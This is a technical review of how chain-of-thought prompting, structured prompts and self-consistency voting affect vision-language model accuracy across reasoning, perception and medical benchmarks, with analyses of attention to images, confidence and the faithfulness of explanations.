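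The one loss on LogicVista is probably not a real exception. When told to "Think step by step", Qwen2.5-VL-7B answered about four fewer of the 448 questions correctly than it did with direct prompting. But it scored 42.4 percent with structured CoT prompting and 44.4 percent with plan-and-solve prompting, both above its direct score of 39.1 percent. An evaluator who tried only "Think step by step" would wrongly conclude that written reasoning doesn't help this model with logic.

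MMStar has both perception and reasoning categories in the same multiple-choice format, which allows a comparison within one benchmark. In Sammani and colleagues' breakdown of the seven Qwen models' scores, CoT prompting raised mathematics scores for all seven, by 4 to 20 points, and lowered coarse perception scores for six, by 1 to 7 points. Fine-grained perception scores rose for four models and fell for three.

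GPT-5.2, OpenAI's strongest model at the time, showed a similar pattern. CoT prompting raised its score in MMStar's mathematics category from 52.2 to 82.4 percent but lowered its coarse perception score from 76.3 to 73.5 percent. Its RealWorldQA score stayed at 73.6 percent. CoT may therefore reduce perception accuracy less in stronger models, but this is only one model.

Sammani and colleagues conclude that small models benefit most from methods of this kind. With a single chain of thought, however, whether small models gain more depends on the benchmark. On WeMath, Qwen3-VL-2B gained 20.5 points and Qwen3-VL-32B gained 13.4, but on LogicVista the 2B model gained only 5.4 and the 32B model gained 22.1. A small model has more room to improve on problems it can solve by working in steps, but on harder problems it may be unable to carry out the steps correctly.

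### Whether the longer instructions help

More elaborate instructions don't generally beat "Think step by step". Seven Qwen models and two Molmo2 models ran all four of the methods below, and averaging over these nine gives the following prompt effects, in points:

| Method | WeMath | LogicVista | RealWorldQA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zero-shot CoT | +10.0 | +10.0 | −3.3 |
| Structured CoT | +8.3 | +11.5 | −6.7 |
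| Describe-answer | −0.3 | −1.1 | −1.1 |
| Compositional CoT | +2.2 | +0.6 | −3.5 |

The table omits plan-and-solve prompting because three of these models were not tested with it. Across the ten models that were, including InternVL3.5, its accuracy was within half a point of zero-shot CoT's on both WeMath and RealWorldQA.

Structured CoT prompting did about as well as plain CoT prompting on reasoning questions but lowered accuracy twice as much on perception questions. Small models lost the most accuracy. Molmo2-4B fell from 73.3 to 55.0 percent on RealWorldQA and Qwen3-VL-2B from 65.1 to 52.9, while Qwen3-VL-32B lost less than a point. The structured prompt's instruction to break the question into "concepts and components" makes little sense for a question about which way a car is facing, but a small model may follow it anyway. GPT-5.2, however, gained 4.2 points on RealWorldQA with the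 structured prompt.

Compositional CoT prompting, designed for models that take images, gained far less on WeMath and LogicVista than an instruction borrowed from text-only models. Describe-answer prompting gained nothing on average. Both methods probably fall short because, as in the triangle example, they have the model write down what is in the picture and then answer with a letter, with no help on the steps in between. One exception is Qwen3-VL-2B, which gained 13.3 points on WeMath from the scene graph and 9.5 points from the description, perhaps because having the labels as text helps such a small model.

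On average, neither method improved accuracy on perception questions. A full caption can omit the detail that the question is about or describe it wrongly. The scene-graph prompt instructs the model to describe what is relevant to the question, but it still lowered the RealWorldQA scores of all nine models.

The methods also differ in speed. On Qwen3-VL-32B, direct prompting took an average of 0.2 seconds per question, compared with 12.2 for zero-shot CoT, 19.5 for structured CoT, 17.5 for compositional CoT and 26.9 for describe-answer. Sammani and colleagues recommend plain CoT prompting as the best trade-off between time and accuracy, and the averages above support that for reasoning questions.

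### Everyday photographs in 2023

Awal and colleagues tested chain-of-thought prompting on LLaVA 13B and two sizes of BLIP-2 with Flan-T5, the only models in their study that could produce reasoning without being shown examples. All three scored lower with it on every benchmark. Results like these are part of the reason some people think chain-of-thought prompting fails for images.

With chain-of-thought (CoT) prompting, accuracy on A-OKVQA fell from 54.7 to 47.4 percent for the larger BLIP-2 model and from 52.7 to 45.6 percent for LLaVA. On OK-VQA, they lost 8.0 and 12.6 points. The CoT scores are the better of two templates. The study used a language model to shorten the replies before scoring, so long answers alone probably don't explain the drop.

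The reasoning was often poor. Awal and colleagues found that LLaVA tended to write long explanations and mention things that weren't in the picture. When they cut BLIP-2's reasoning to one sentence before asking for the answer, its A-OKVQA score fell further, to 44.9 percent. Putting the reasoning before the question instead raised the score to 49.9 percent, still well below the direct score.

Most questions in these benchmarks need few steps, so CoT prompting had little opportunity to help. Later models still don't gain on such questions, but they lose much less. In the 2026 results of Sammani and colleagues, CoT prompting lowered A-OKVQA accuracy for eight of nine models. The average drop across all nine was about 1 point, and the largest was 2.8. The comparison is approximate because the 2023 study scored free-text answers, while the 2026 scores appear to come from the multiple-choice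 version.

### Exam questions in 2024

A year later, MMMU-Pro (Yue et al.) tested stronger models on harder questions and reported results more favourable to step-by-step reasoning. Claude 3.5 Sonnet's accuracy on the ten-option version rose from 42.7 to 55.0 percent when it could reason before answering. LLaVA-OneVision-72B barely gained, and VILA-1.5-40B's accuracy fell sharply.

They also broke down the effect by discipline for two models, using the screenshot form of the benchmark. These are accuracies in percent, direct and then CoT:

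| Discipline | GPT-4o | LLaVA-OneVision-72B |
|---|---|---|
| Business | 42.8 → 57.5 | 24.5 → 29.3 |
| Technology and engineering | 23.2 → 37.7 | 20.7 → 23.0 |
| Science | 38.5 → 46.7 | 22.6 → 23.9 |
| Health and medicine | 44.3 → 49.7 | 20.8 → 19.2 |
| Humanities and social science | 57.9 → 60.1 | 36.6 → 32.1 |
| Art and design | 61.6 → 63.1 | 37.5 → 20.4 |

For GPT-4o, the gains were largest in business and engineering, where questions often involve calculation, and smallest in art and the humanities. LLaVA-OneVision-72B followed roughly the same order, but its effects were much lower throughout.

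Yue and colleagues suggest that CoT prompting is less suited to subjects that require subjective interpretation. That fits GPT-4o's small gains in art, but it can't explain why LLaVA-OneVision-72B lost 17 points on the same questions. For VILA-1.5-40B, they suggest that a model that follows instructions poorly may fail to produce coherent reasoning or keep to the required answer format. This may also apply to LLaVA-OneVision-72B, and it seems a more plausible explanation for a loss of that size. The two prompts asked for different answer formats, so some of the missing answers may have been correct but unreadable.

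Ismithdeen and colleagues later also found a gain for GPT-4o, whose accuracy on MMMU-Pro rose by almost 14 points when the prompt let it write before answering (see the section on wording).

### Perception and reasoning in the same study

Jiang and colleagues designed MME-CoT to measure the benefit and the harm separately. It has 837 reasoning questions and 293 perception questions. GPT-4o mini extracts a final answer from each output, so verbose replies should cost little. Here are six of the models that gave usable results with both prompts, with accuracies in percent, direct and then CoT:

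| Model | Perception questions | Reasoning questions |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 72.0 → 71.0 | 35.5 → 40.6 |
| Qwen2-VL-72B | 75.4 → 68.9 | 36.2 → 38.6 |
| InternVL2.5-8B | 64.2 → 57.3 | 29.4 → 30.3 |
| Qwen2-VL-7B | 63.1 → 60.1 | 30.8 → 26.0 |
| LLaVA-OneVision-72B | 60.8 → 61.1 | 28.2 → 27.6 |
| LLaVA-OneVision-7B | 49.8 → 46.1 | 19.4 → 16.4 |

CoT prompting lowered scores on perception questions for seven of the nine models with usable results, and raised them by only 0.3 points for each of the other two. On reasoning questions, five models improved and four got worse. The largest gain was 5.1 points, for GPT-4o, and the largest loss was 4.8 points, for Qwen2-VL-7B.

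The benchmark's method of sorting questions is partly circular. Jiang and colleagues first ran GPT-4o and Qwen2-VL-7B with both prompts and treated a better score with CoT as a sign that a category of questions needed reasoning. Human experts then reviewed the individual questions and made the final decision. This makes GPT-4o more likely to gain from CoT on the reasoning questions and not on the perception ones, which is what happened. Results from models not used in the sorting, such as InternVL2.5-8B and Qwen2-VL-72B, are better evidence. With CoT, both lost more than 6 points on perception and gained slightly on reasoning.

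The models in this table date from 2024. The newer models that Sammani and colleagues tested gained far more accuracy from step-by-step reasoning on reasoning questions, but still usually lost accuracy on perception questions.

### Benchmarks that are too hard to show an effect

Two other studies from 2025 found that CoT prompting made almost no difference, but neither provides much evidence about models that can do the task.

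*Multimodal Inconsistency Reasoning (MMIR)* (Yan, Fan and colleagues, 2025) tested models on finding an error, such as a brand name that contradicts the rest of the page, planted in each of 534 web pages, slides and posters. Four open models with 4 to 8 billion parameters answered between 14 and 18 percent correctly without chain-of-thought (CoT) prompting. CoT prompting changed the accuracy of InternVL2.5-8B by +2.24 percentage points, Qwen2.5-VL-7B by +0.28, Phi-3.5-Vision by −0.38 and LLaVA-NeXT-7B by −1.78. The largest change equals about 12 of the 534 items. Yan and colleagues didn't run the comparison on the two stronger models, o1 and GPT-4o, because the developers' guidance advised against adding such instructions.

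Xu, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *VisuLogic*, used 1,000 four-option puzzles about shapes, symmetry, rotation and similar patterns. People answered 51.4 percent correctly, and random guessing scored 24.9 percent. These are the models' accuracies, in percent:

| Model | Direct | CoT |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 26.0 | 26.3 |
| GPT-4o mini | 23.1 | 24.3 |
| Kimi (latest version) | 25.1 | 25.9 |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 25.9 | 26.0 |
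| InternVL2.5-38B | 25.0 | 24.9 |

Xu and colleagues conclude that CoT prompting brings minimal improvement in visual reasoning and suggest that models learned to reason in steps mainly from text. But every score in the table is within 2 points of random guessing, with a standard error of about 1.4 points. A model that can't solve the puzzles under any prompt is still guessing when the prompt changes. The result shows that step-by-step instructions weren't enough to make these models solve the puzzles, but it gives no reason to expect so little improvement on problems that a model can partly solve.

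The breakdown by puzzle type shows how misleading small subsets can be. For Qwen2.5-VL-7B, CoT prompting appeared to raise accuracy by 17.2 points on puzzles about style and lower it by 13.2 points on those in the "other" category. Each category has only about 100 puzzles, and the overall difference was 0.1 points.

### Does chain-of-thought prompting work for images?

CoT raised accuracy in 25 of the 26 comparisons that Sammani and colleagues made across WeMath and LogicVista, so the general claim that "CoT doesn't work for vision" is wrong. The claim is mostly right for everyday perception questions, given the losses on RealWorldQA and A-OKVQA. Task type, model generation and instruction following all affect the result, and the existing data partly separate their effects.

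The effect of task type shows up when the model stays the same. Qwen3-VL-2B followed the same instruction on both WeMath and RealWorldQA, gaining 20.5 points on one and losing 4.5 on the other. A single average over mixed questions can hide this. Suppose a benchmark contained only questions like those in WeMath, where the average effect over 13 models was +10.0 points, and in RealWorldQA, where it was −4.4. If w is the share of questions like those in WeMath, then

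```
average effect = 10.0 × w − 4.4 × (1 − w)

which is zero when w = 4.4 / 14.4 ≈ 0.31
```

CoT prompting would therefore lower the overall score if fewer than about 31 percent of the questions were of the WeMath type. Two evaluators testing the same model could correctly report opposite effects if their benchmarks had different proportions of these questions.

To see the effect of model generation, it helps to hold the benchmark, the prompt and the approximate size constant. These are the CoT effects for two generations of Qwen, in points:

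| Benchmark | Qwen2.5-VL-7B | Qwen3-VL-8B | Qwen2.5-VL-32B | Qwen3-VL-32B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| WeMath | +7.1 | +16.6 | +8.5 | +13.4 |
| LogicVista | −0.9 | +14.5 | +11.2 | +22.1 |
| HallusionBench | −2.4 | +3.6 | +0.4 | +3.4 |
| RealWorldQA | −4.3 | +2.5 | −4.4 | −2.6 |

HallusionBench consists of yes/no questions that test whether a model reports things that aren't in the image. In all eight comparisons, the newer model gained more or lost less. It seems to make better use of written reasoning rather than being better at everything, since the two smaller models scored within 2 points of each other on WeMath and LogicVista with direct prompting. It probably also writes more reasoning, since its CoT outputs took 5.9 seconds on average, compared with 2.1 for the older model. We can't tell from the data which part of its training made the difference.

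Comparing two prompts is informative only if they produce different behaviour, so it matters whether a model follows instructions. Sammani and colleagues looked at LLaVA-OneVision-7B and SmolVLM2-2.2B, two models from families in which other studies had found chain-of-thought prompting ineffective. In their examples, both models answered immediately without reasoning first, even though they were prompted to do so. Removing the format instruction, which might have interfered, didn't help.

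Jiang and colleagues found the opposite failure in Mulberry, LLaVA-CoT, Virgo-72B, QVQ-72B and Kimi k1.5, which often wrote long reasoning even when the prompt demanded only the answer. They marked the prompt effects for these models as unreliable. For example, Kimi k1.5 scored 40.0 percent on reasoning questions with both prompts, but the equal scores don't show whether its reasoning helped.

Both failures push the measured effect towards zero. Let r1 be the share of outputs that contain reasoning under the CoT prompt, r0 the share that contain it under the direct prompt, and d the change in accuracy when the model does reason. If d is about the same for all questions, then

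```
measured prompt effect ≈ (r1 − r0) × d
```

Suppose reasoning raises a model's accuracy by 10 points. The measured gain from a chain-of-thought prompt will be only 1 point if the model reasons in 10 percent of its outputs under that prompt and none under a direct prompt, or if it reasons in all of its outputs under the chain-of-thought prompt and 90 percent under the direct one. An evaluator can easily distinguish these cases from one where reasoning has no effect by comparing output lengths under the two prompts.

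A CoT prompt can also lower accuracy when a model follows instructions poorly. Some models break the answer format when they write at length, which may have happened on MMMU-Pro. Jiang and colleagues also observed LLaVA-OneVision-7B repeating the same words on certain types of question. In such cases the prompt disrupts the output, so the lower score isn't evidence that sound reasoning would reduce accuracy.

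On RealWorldQA, the running times indicate that the Qwen3-VL models wrote out reasoning when asked and answered briefly otherwise. Three of the four still lost accuracy when asked to reason, so failure to follow the prompt doesn't explain the losses. A possible cause, which the next section examines, is that models attend less to the image as their text gets longer.

The division into perception and reasoning questions also doesn't fully explain the effect of CoT prompting. As noted earlier, several open models lost accuracy with CoT prompting on *SpatialViz-Bench*, even though its tasks require reasoning about how objects look after folding, rotation or similar changes. In the triangle problem, the model can write down each intermediate result exactly as a number, whereas the position of every face of a half-folded box is much harder to put into words.

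Xu and colleagues gave eight text-only language models a detailed description of each VisuLogic puzzle in place of the image, and the best scored 28.0 percent, barely above guessing. The descriptions left out details needed for the solution, such as the exact arrangement of dots. A chain of thought in words has the same limitation, so it is likely to help most when the steps of a problem can be written as words, numbers or symbols.

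## Why written reasoning can lower accuracy on visual questions

Chain-of-thought (CoT) prompting often costs a model a few points on perception questions, even when the model follows the instruction. There are four main explanations, and each suggests a different remedy:

| Proposed cause | What goes wrong | What should help |
|---|---|---|
| Early misreading | The model writes down a wrong detail and builds on it | Marking the relevant region or supplying a correct description |
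| Fading use of the image | The model relies more and more on its own text | Stopping earlier or showing the image again |
| Reliance on what is usually true | The model infers what the scene ought to contain | Making the model locate the object before it answers |
| Truncated or badly formatted output | The answer is missing or unreadable | A longer limit or better answer extraction |

The best-supported explanation is that models misread the image early on. They also attend less to the image as they write, but this seems to account for only a small part of the lost accuracy. Relying on what is usually true matters most when an image shows something unexpected. Format problems can't explain most of the recent results.

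For CoT prompting to do worse than direct prompting, writing out the reasoning must add errors or make them harder to undo, since a model can misread a sign under either. Writing can add errors by making the answer depend on more observations. If a chain of thought contains five observations about the image, each with an independent 95 percent chance of being correct, all five are correct only 77 percent of the time. Wu, Yang and colleagues (2026) also point out in *Better Eyes, Better Thoughts* that words can be coarser than the visual tokens they describe. A model may be unsure whether a shadow on a scan is a lesion, but once it has written "a lesion", its later steps tend to build on that.

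### Truncated or badly formatted output

Sammani and colleagues recovered missing answers with a second request, so missing endings are unlikely to explain the losses in the models they tested. They also repeated the experiments with a limit of 300 tokens instead of 1,024. If missing endings had caused the losses on RealWorldQA, the lower limit should have made those losses much larger, but no model's CoT score fell by more than 0.8 points.

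Wu and colleagues used a direct prompt that asks for a word or phrase and a CoT prompt that asks for the answer in a box. With these same two prompts, CoT raised Qwen3-VL's accuracy on five general benchmarks and lowered it on five medical ones. If the model were generally unable to use the box format, its accuracy would have fallen on both sets.

### Stopping the reasoning early

In *More Thought, Less Accuracy?*, Tian, Zou and colleagues (2025) tested whether long reasoning lowers accuracy by making models answer before they had finished reasoning. They used three reasoning models with about 7 billion parameters, R1-OneVision, VLAA-Thinker and Vision-R1, and interrupted the reasoning at commas, full stops and line breaks. Accuracy rose over the early part of the reasoning, levelled off and then began to fall. On MMStar and HallusionBench, it ended more than 2 points below its peak, which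 cancelled almost all of the earlier gain.

GPT-5 classified Vision-R1's wrong answers by their main error, using the image, the question, the correct answer and Vision-R1's reasoning. It attributed 55.23 percent of the failures to perception, such as misreading a chart or describing something that wasn't in the image, and 33.05 percent to logic, such as an arithmetic mistake. Most of the rest were knowledge errors.

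Most failures involve perception, but reasoning didn't necessarily cause them, because the model might have misread the same images without it. A more relevant figure is that 32.35 percent of the perception errors were recoverable, meaning that the model gave the correct answer at some earlier stopping point. This measure is generous because it counts a correct answer at any stopping point, and a model that wavers between four options will sometimes land on the right one. With a single stopping point, fixed in advance at 20, 40, 60 or 80 percent of the reasoning, only 4.5 to 8.8 percent of errors were recoverable. The measure also ignores correct answers that the model would have lost by stopping early. The 2-point fall from the peak includes both gains and losses, so it's a better guide to the size of the problem.

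The token-budget experiment by Sammani and colleagues tests the same idea on models prompted to reason. The table compares the cost or benefit of CoT prompting on RealWorldQA with the effect of cutting the reasoning at 300 tokens, all in points:

| Model | CoT effect on RealWorldQA | Effect of the 300-token limit on RealWorldQA | Effect of the 300-token limit on WeMath |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-VL-4B | −1.96 | +0.79 | −11.32 |
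| Qwen3-VL-8B | +2.49 | −0.79 | −6.04 |
| Qwen3-VL-32B | −2.61 | 0.00 | −7.25 |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | −4.32 | +0.13 | −2.24 |
| Qwen2.5-VL-32B | −4.44 | 0.00 | −5.57 |
| Qwen2.5-VL-72B | −2.09 | +2.22 | +0.05 |

The shorter limit lowered accuracy for five of the six models on WeMath, so the later reasoning steps were useful there, but it made little difference on RealWorldQA. Sammani and colleagues conclude that models "lose focus" when they write more than they need to. For plain CoT prompting, only Qwen2.5-VL-72B clearly fits that description. Three of the other four models that lost accuracy recovered almost none of it under the shorter limit, so their losses came from the first 300 tokens.

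Excessive length better explains the drop in accuracy for methods that produce more text. When Qwen2.5-VL-72B rewrote its own solutions, a method called self-refinement, its accuracy on RealWorldQA fell from 69.7 to 49.7 percent, and the 300-token limit restored 10.1 points. GPT-5.2 lost only 1.7 points with self-refinement, so a stronger model may be much less vulnerable.

### Attention to the image

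When a transformer generates a token, it gives each earlier token an attention weight, which controls how much that earlier token contributes to the computation. Tian and colleagues added up the weights on the image tokens and averaged the total over the model's layers. In the MathVerse geometry problem they plotted, the image's share of attention fell to almost nothing as Vision-R1 reasoned. Sammani and colleagues found a similar decline when they averaged over whole benchmarks. Attention to the image peaked early, and attention to the model's own text soon overtook it. Even in the single layer and attention head with the most weight on the image, that weight fell steadily.

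Some of this decline is automatic. The weights in each head sum to one, so

```
image share = E_img / (E_img + E_prompt + E_gen)
```

where each E is the sum of the exponentiated attention scores for the image, the prompt or the generated text. Suppose these sums are 30, 20 and 50. The image share is then 30 percent. If the model writes more and E_gen rises to 250, the share falls to 10 percent, even though the scores for the image haven't changed.

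A model can still use visual information when little of its attention goes to image tokens, because earlier text tokens can carry information from the image in their internal vectors, and attention to those tokens passes it on. Attention weights show which tokens a computation draws on, but not whether the information from them changed the answer or whether the model interpreted it correctly.

Sammani and colleagues deleted the image tokens partway through the reasoning, on 300 questions per benchmark, to test whether the later steps need the image. Deleting them early clearly lowered accuracy, but deleting them after about 200 generated tokens had almost no effect. This is good evidence that models take in most of the visual information early, although deletion at that point can't affect a chain of reasoning that has already ended. The result also fits the explanation that models misread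 the image early, since a model that no longer uses the image is unlikely to notice its mistake, but it doesn't show that more attention to the image would help.

Tian and colleagues tried to increase attention to the image during reasoning. Inserting a smaller copy of the image at four points in the reasoning raised VLAA-Thinker's average accuracy over ten benchmarks from 51.7 to 53.2 percent. Inserting a sentence such as "I have to look back" raised it to 52.3 percent. Both changes sharply increased attention to the image, so using the image less as the reasoning continues probably lowers accuracy somewhat, but the gains were small.

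Their training experiments show that attending more to the image was not enough to raise accuracy much. Training that rewarded correct answers gave an average accuracy of 51.6 percent on six benchmarks. Replacing part of that procedure with a reward for giving the image a high share of attention gave almost the same result, 51.8 percent. A third version stopped the model at points in its reasoning, showed it a true or false statement about the image, and rewarded it for judging the statement correctly. That version reached 56.0 percent.

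The true-or-false statements also directly measure how well a model can still use the image. Before this training, Qwen2.5-VL-7B's accuracy on them fell as its reasoning went on, nearly to the 50 percent expected from guessing. This measure is more informative than an attention curve because it tests what the model can report about the picture. However, a statement about a bus is an odd input in the middle of a calculation, and that may account for some of the decline.

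### Correcting the reading of medical images

Wu and colleagues compared direct and chain-of-thought (CoT) prompting for seven models on five medical benchmarks. CoT prompting lowered accuracy in 34 of the 35 comparisons. The average loss ranged from 1.4 points for Grok-4-fast to 14.3 for Hulu-Med-7B, a model trained for medicine. Gemini-3-Flash lost 5.1 points and Qwen3-VL-8B lost 3.3.

They suspected that models describe subtle medical findings badly and then reason from the bad description. To test this, they gave four models extra help on SLAKE, a set of questions about medical scans. One form of help was a box marking the relevant region, supplied as coordinates in the prompt. The other was a description of the image written by a stronger medical model. These are the accuracies in percent, direct and then CoT:

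| Model | No help | Description | Region and description |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-VL-8B | 71.91 → 66.16 | 82.00 → 81.24 | 84.35 → 84.45 |
| InternVL3-8B | 73.99 → 68.71 | 82.00 → 80.02 | 85.11 → 85.29 |
| Lingshu-7B | 82.00 → 75.77 | 82.37 → 78.51 | 85.57 → 85.77 |
| Hulu-Med-7B | 87.37 → 63.24 | 87.56 → 71.82 | 88.50 → 77.85 |

Marking the region without a description also reduced the CoT loss, from 5.3 to 2.6 points for InternVL3, from 6.2 to 1.3 for Lingshu, and from 24.1 to 15.0 for Hulu-Med.

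With both forms of help, CoT prompting came out ahead for three models. Wu and colleagues describe this as a reversal, but the lead is at most 0.2 points, which is effectively a tie. Better visual information removed the loss from written reasoning for these models. Hulu-Med's loss shrank by more than half but was still 10.7 points, so something else must be hurting that model, perhaps medical training that favoured short answers, or trouble with the box format.

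This experiment is stronger evidence than a correlation between reasoning length and errors. Hard questions may lead a model both to write more and to make more mistakes, so long answers could be less accurate even if length did no harm. The experiment changes only the help and keeps the questions and models the same, so differences in question difficulty can't explain the result.

A good description may contain the answer, so the model could respond to either prompt just by reading the text. This would narrow the gap between the two scores even if the original problem had nothing to do with perception. The box is a cleaner test because it gives a location without describing what is there. It removed about half of the accuracy loss for InternVL3 and nearly four-fifths for Lingshu.

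Wu and colleagues also found that blurring the images, removing them or replacing them with black ones lowered CoT accuracy more sharply than direct accuracy. Wrong regions and descriptions severely lowered CoT accuracy too. Written reasoning therefore seems to depend more than direct answering on accurate visual information. Direct answers stayed fairly accurate without an image, which suggests that some of their advantage comes from good guesses about what is usually true, so a higher direct score isn't necessarily a sign of better perception.

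### Finding the stage that fails

*See, Think, Use* (Ding, Qi and colleagues, 2026) traces a wrong answer to one of three stages: seeing the evidence, reasoning about it, or using it in the answer. The method requires two extra questions per item and no access to the model's weights.

The first probe tests perception by asking the model to draw a box around every instance of the object the question is about. The model passes if it boxes the object, draws no box when the object is absent, or, for counting questions, draws the right number of boxes. The second probe tests reasoning by replacing the image with a correct written description and asking the same question. If the model passes both probes but answers wrongly from the image, it apparently detected the evidence and didn't use it.

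To measure use across many questions, Ding and colleagues compare pairs of images that share a question but differ in the relevant detail:

```
use = share of pairs on which the answer changes,
      among pairs on which the model's own boxes change
```

Any general expectation the question raises is the same for both images, so it can't cause the change. The measure also doesn't need a correct answer. Mathematics problems have no such pairs. For these, the measure is instead based on the problems a model solves from its own description of the figure, and counts how many it also solves from the image.

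They then tested two ways to improve the answers: giving the model more visual tokens, and CoT prompting with a vote over five samples. These are the accuracies of Qwen3-VL-8B, in percent:

| Benchmark | Main difficulty | Direct | More visual tokens | CoT with vote |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| V* | Small objects in large images | 59.2 | 82.7 | 58.1 |
| BEAF (subset) | Whether an object is present | 84.1 | 86.5 | 79.7 |
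| MathVerse | Geometry | 54.1 | 56.2 | 72.5 |
| DynaMath | Mathematics | 39.8 | 42.2 | 70.6 |
| VLMs-are-Biased | Counts that contradict expectations | 4.2 | 8.1 | 9.6 |

More visual tokens helped most with small objects, and CoT prompting helped most with mathematics. InternVL3.5-8B showed the same contrast, although CoT prompting slightly raised its BEAF score instead of lowering it.

The BEAF results show how reasoning can introduce errors based on what is usually true. Some of the benchmark's images are photographs edited to remove one object. Most of the questions that Qwen3-VL got wrong only with CoT prompting were about a removed object. The model wrote that the object was there and justified this by the rest of the scene, for example inferring a horse from a mounted police officer. On the 256 questions where Qwen3-VL had failed the box probe, CoT prompting lowered its accuracy from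 46.9 to 37.9 percent, while more visual tokens raised it to 55.9 percent.

A different failure occurs on VLMs-are-Biased, which includes pictures of familiar things with an altered count, such as a pig with the wrong number of legs. When Qwen3-VL's boxes changed between the original and the edited picture, its answer changed only 10.9 percent of the time. CoT prompting raised this to only 13.6 percent, while putting the model's own boxes in the prompt before the question raised it to 60.9 percent. Combining this step with more visual tokens increased Qwen3-VL's accuracy on the edited pictures from 8.1 to 29.8 percent.

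Making the model locate objects first can lower accuracy, because any mistake in the boxes carries over into the answer. On BEAF, models sometimes drew a box where the removed object had been. On the questions where this happened, Qwen3-VL answered 46.7 percent correctly without the box in the prompt and none correctly with it.

These experiments also give a reason to be careful with tests that remove the image. Replacing the image with a grey one changed 94.6 percent of Qwen3-VL's answers on VLMs-are-Biased, but this does not show that the model had been using the visual evidence. The picture mainly made the model recall the usual count, which it gave for 75.9 percent of the edited pictures but only 16.6 percent of the same questions without an image.

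Chain-of-thought (CoT) prompting lowered Qwen3-VL's measured use of images on BEAF from 92.2 to 85.9 percent, but slightly raised InternVL3.5's. Both models' scores rose on the mathematics problems. These results don't support a general claim that reasoning makes models ignore images.

To check whether the diagnosis was useful, Ding and colleagues gave extra visual tokens to questions that failed the seeing probe and used CoT prompting on those that failed the reasoning probe. Qwen3-VL then scored 80.6 percent on V* and 72.0 percent on MathVerse. When they swapped the two remedies, the scores fell to 58.6 and 56.0 percent. However, they used the answer key to decide which probes each question had failed, so the results show that the diagnosis has value, but not that an evaluator could already use it on unlabelled questions.

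The box probe also tests the ability to draw boxes. On V*, InternVL3.5 placed its boxes correctly for only 0.5 percent of the questions but answered 52.9 percent correctly, compared with 35.1 percent without the image. It must have seen some details that it couldn't locate with a box. If a model is bad at drawing boxes, a failed probe is therefore weaker evidence that it didn't see the detail.

### Confidence and stated reasons

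An evaluator may want a model's confidence as well as its answer, for instance to send doubtful cases to a person. One common measure of confidence is the probability the model assigns to the words of its answer. Welch, Konuk and Smith (2026) found in *The Cost of Reasoning* that CoT prompting makes this measure much less useful, even where it improves accuracy.

They scored how well confidence separates right answers from wrong ones. A score of 1 means a perfect ranking, and 0 means no better than random. They also measured confidence by how often ten sampled answers agreed. These are the results for Qwen3-VL-8B, direct and then CoT:

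| Benchmark | Accuracy (%) | Ranking by answer probability | Ranking by agreement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Oxford-IIIT Pet | 79.3 → 76.2 | 0.710 → 0.231 | 0.525 → 0.264 |
| OK-VQA | 55.9 → 52.1 | 0.525 → 0.241 | 0.436 → 0.478 |
| MMMU-Pro, screenshot form | 38.1 → 46.0 | 0.450 → 0.123 | 0.107 → 0.434 |
| MathVista | 63.6 → 70.4 | 0.432 → 0.219 | 0.345 → 0.684 |

A model often writes its answer in the reasoning before giving it as the final answer, which makes that answer easy to predict from the text, whether or not it's correct. In one example, a model measuring an object became more confident in "3 inches" as it reasoned, although the correct answer was 2 inches.

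Welch and colleagues tested this explanation by masking every mention of the final answer in the reasoning and recalculating the answer's probability. On 3,900 OK-VQA questions, the ranking score rose from 0.141 to 0.475, close to the 0.498 of direct prompting. Masking the same number of random tokens raised it only to 0.210. With CoT prompting, agreement between samples gave a better ranking than answer probability on all four benchmarks. On Oxford-IIIT Pet, which tests identification of cat and dog breeds, agreement had only a small lead, and its score was about half its score with direct prompting.

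The reasoning may also be a poor guide to why the model gave its answer. *Counterfactual Tests for Measuring Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness in Visual Language Models* (2026) tested eight open models on pairs of images that differed by one removed object. If removing a backpack greatly changes the probabilities of the possible answers, the backpack mattered, and a faithful explanation should usually mention it. The study measured how strongly the size of this change in probabilities correlated with whether the explanation mentioned the object.

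For CoT prompting, the average correlation was 0.200 on A-OKVQA and 0.129 on SNLI-VE, a test of whether an image supports a statement. The models sometimes left out an object that had strongly affected the answer and mentioned one that had hardly mattered. Explanations written after the answer had higher but still weak correlations, at 0.303 and 0.264. The study presents these as tests of behaviour, which can't prove what happened inside the model. In a manual check of 141 examples from the automatic procedure, 87.9 percent had a correct edit and description.

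Error analyses based on written reasoning, including GPT-5's sorting of Vision-R1's failures, can misidentify the cause of an error. A misread chart in the text is evidence of a perception error, but the model may have reached its answer for a reason that isn't in the text. Experiments that change the image or the prompt and measure the answer don't depend on the written reasoning.

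## Self-consistency: sampling several answers and voting

Self-consistency means sampling a model several times and choosing the most common answer. An evaluator who samples a model ten times to measure its confidence can use the same ten answers for this. On visual questions, self-consistency usually scores 2 to 4 points higher than a single chain of thought but takes several times as much compute. It helps much less when the model keeps giving the same wrong answer, and some of the larger gains in the literature come from a change of answer format.

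### The method

Wang, Wei and colleagues (2022) introduced the method for text-only models in *Self-Consistency Improves Chain of Thought Reasoning in Language Models*. It has three steps:

1. Give the model a chain-of-thought prompt.
2. Sample m outputs instead of decoding greedily, so that the chains differ.
3. Extract the final answer from each output and return the most frequent one.

If a_i is the answer extracted from output i, the method returns

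```
the answer a that maximizes  1[a_1 = a] + 1[a_2 = a] + ... + 1[a_m = a]
```

where 1[...] equals 1 if the two answers match and 0 otherwise. The reasoning itself has no influence on the count. An evaluator also needs a rule for ties and for outputs without a readable answer.

Wang and colleagues reasoned that different valid lines of reasoning often lead to a problem's one correct answer, while faulty ones tend to lead to different answers. Voting over 40 samples raised the accuracy of Google's PaLM-540B on GSM8K, a text-only set of school mathematics problems, from 56.5 to 74.4 percent. Weighting each vote by the length-adjusted probability of its output did no better, at 74.1 percent.

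### What a vote does to one question

Suppose a question has two possible answers, and each sample is correct with probability p, independently of the others. A vote over five samples is correct if at least three of them are:

```
P(vote correct) = 10 p³(1 − p)² + 5 p⁴(1 − p) + p⁵

p = 0.6:   0.3456 + 0.2592 + 0.0778 = 0.683
p = 0.4:   0.2304 + 0.0768 + 0.0102 = 0.317
```

Voting raises accuracy from 60 to 68.3 percent on a question the model usually gets right, and lowers it from 40 to 31.7 percent on one it usually gets wrong. If a benchmark is split evenly between these two kinds of question, average accuracy is 50 percent with or without voting. Taking more samples doesn't help, because accuracy approaches 100 percent on the first kind and zero on the second.

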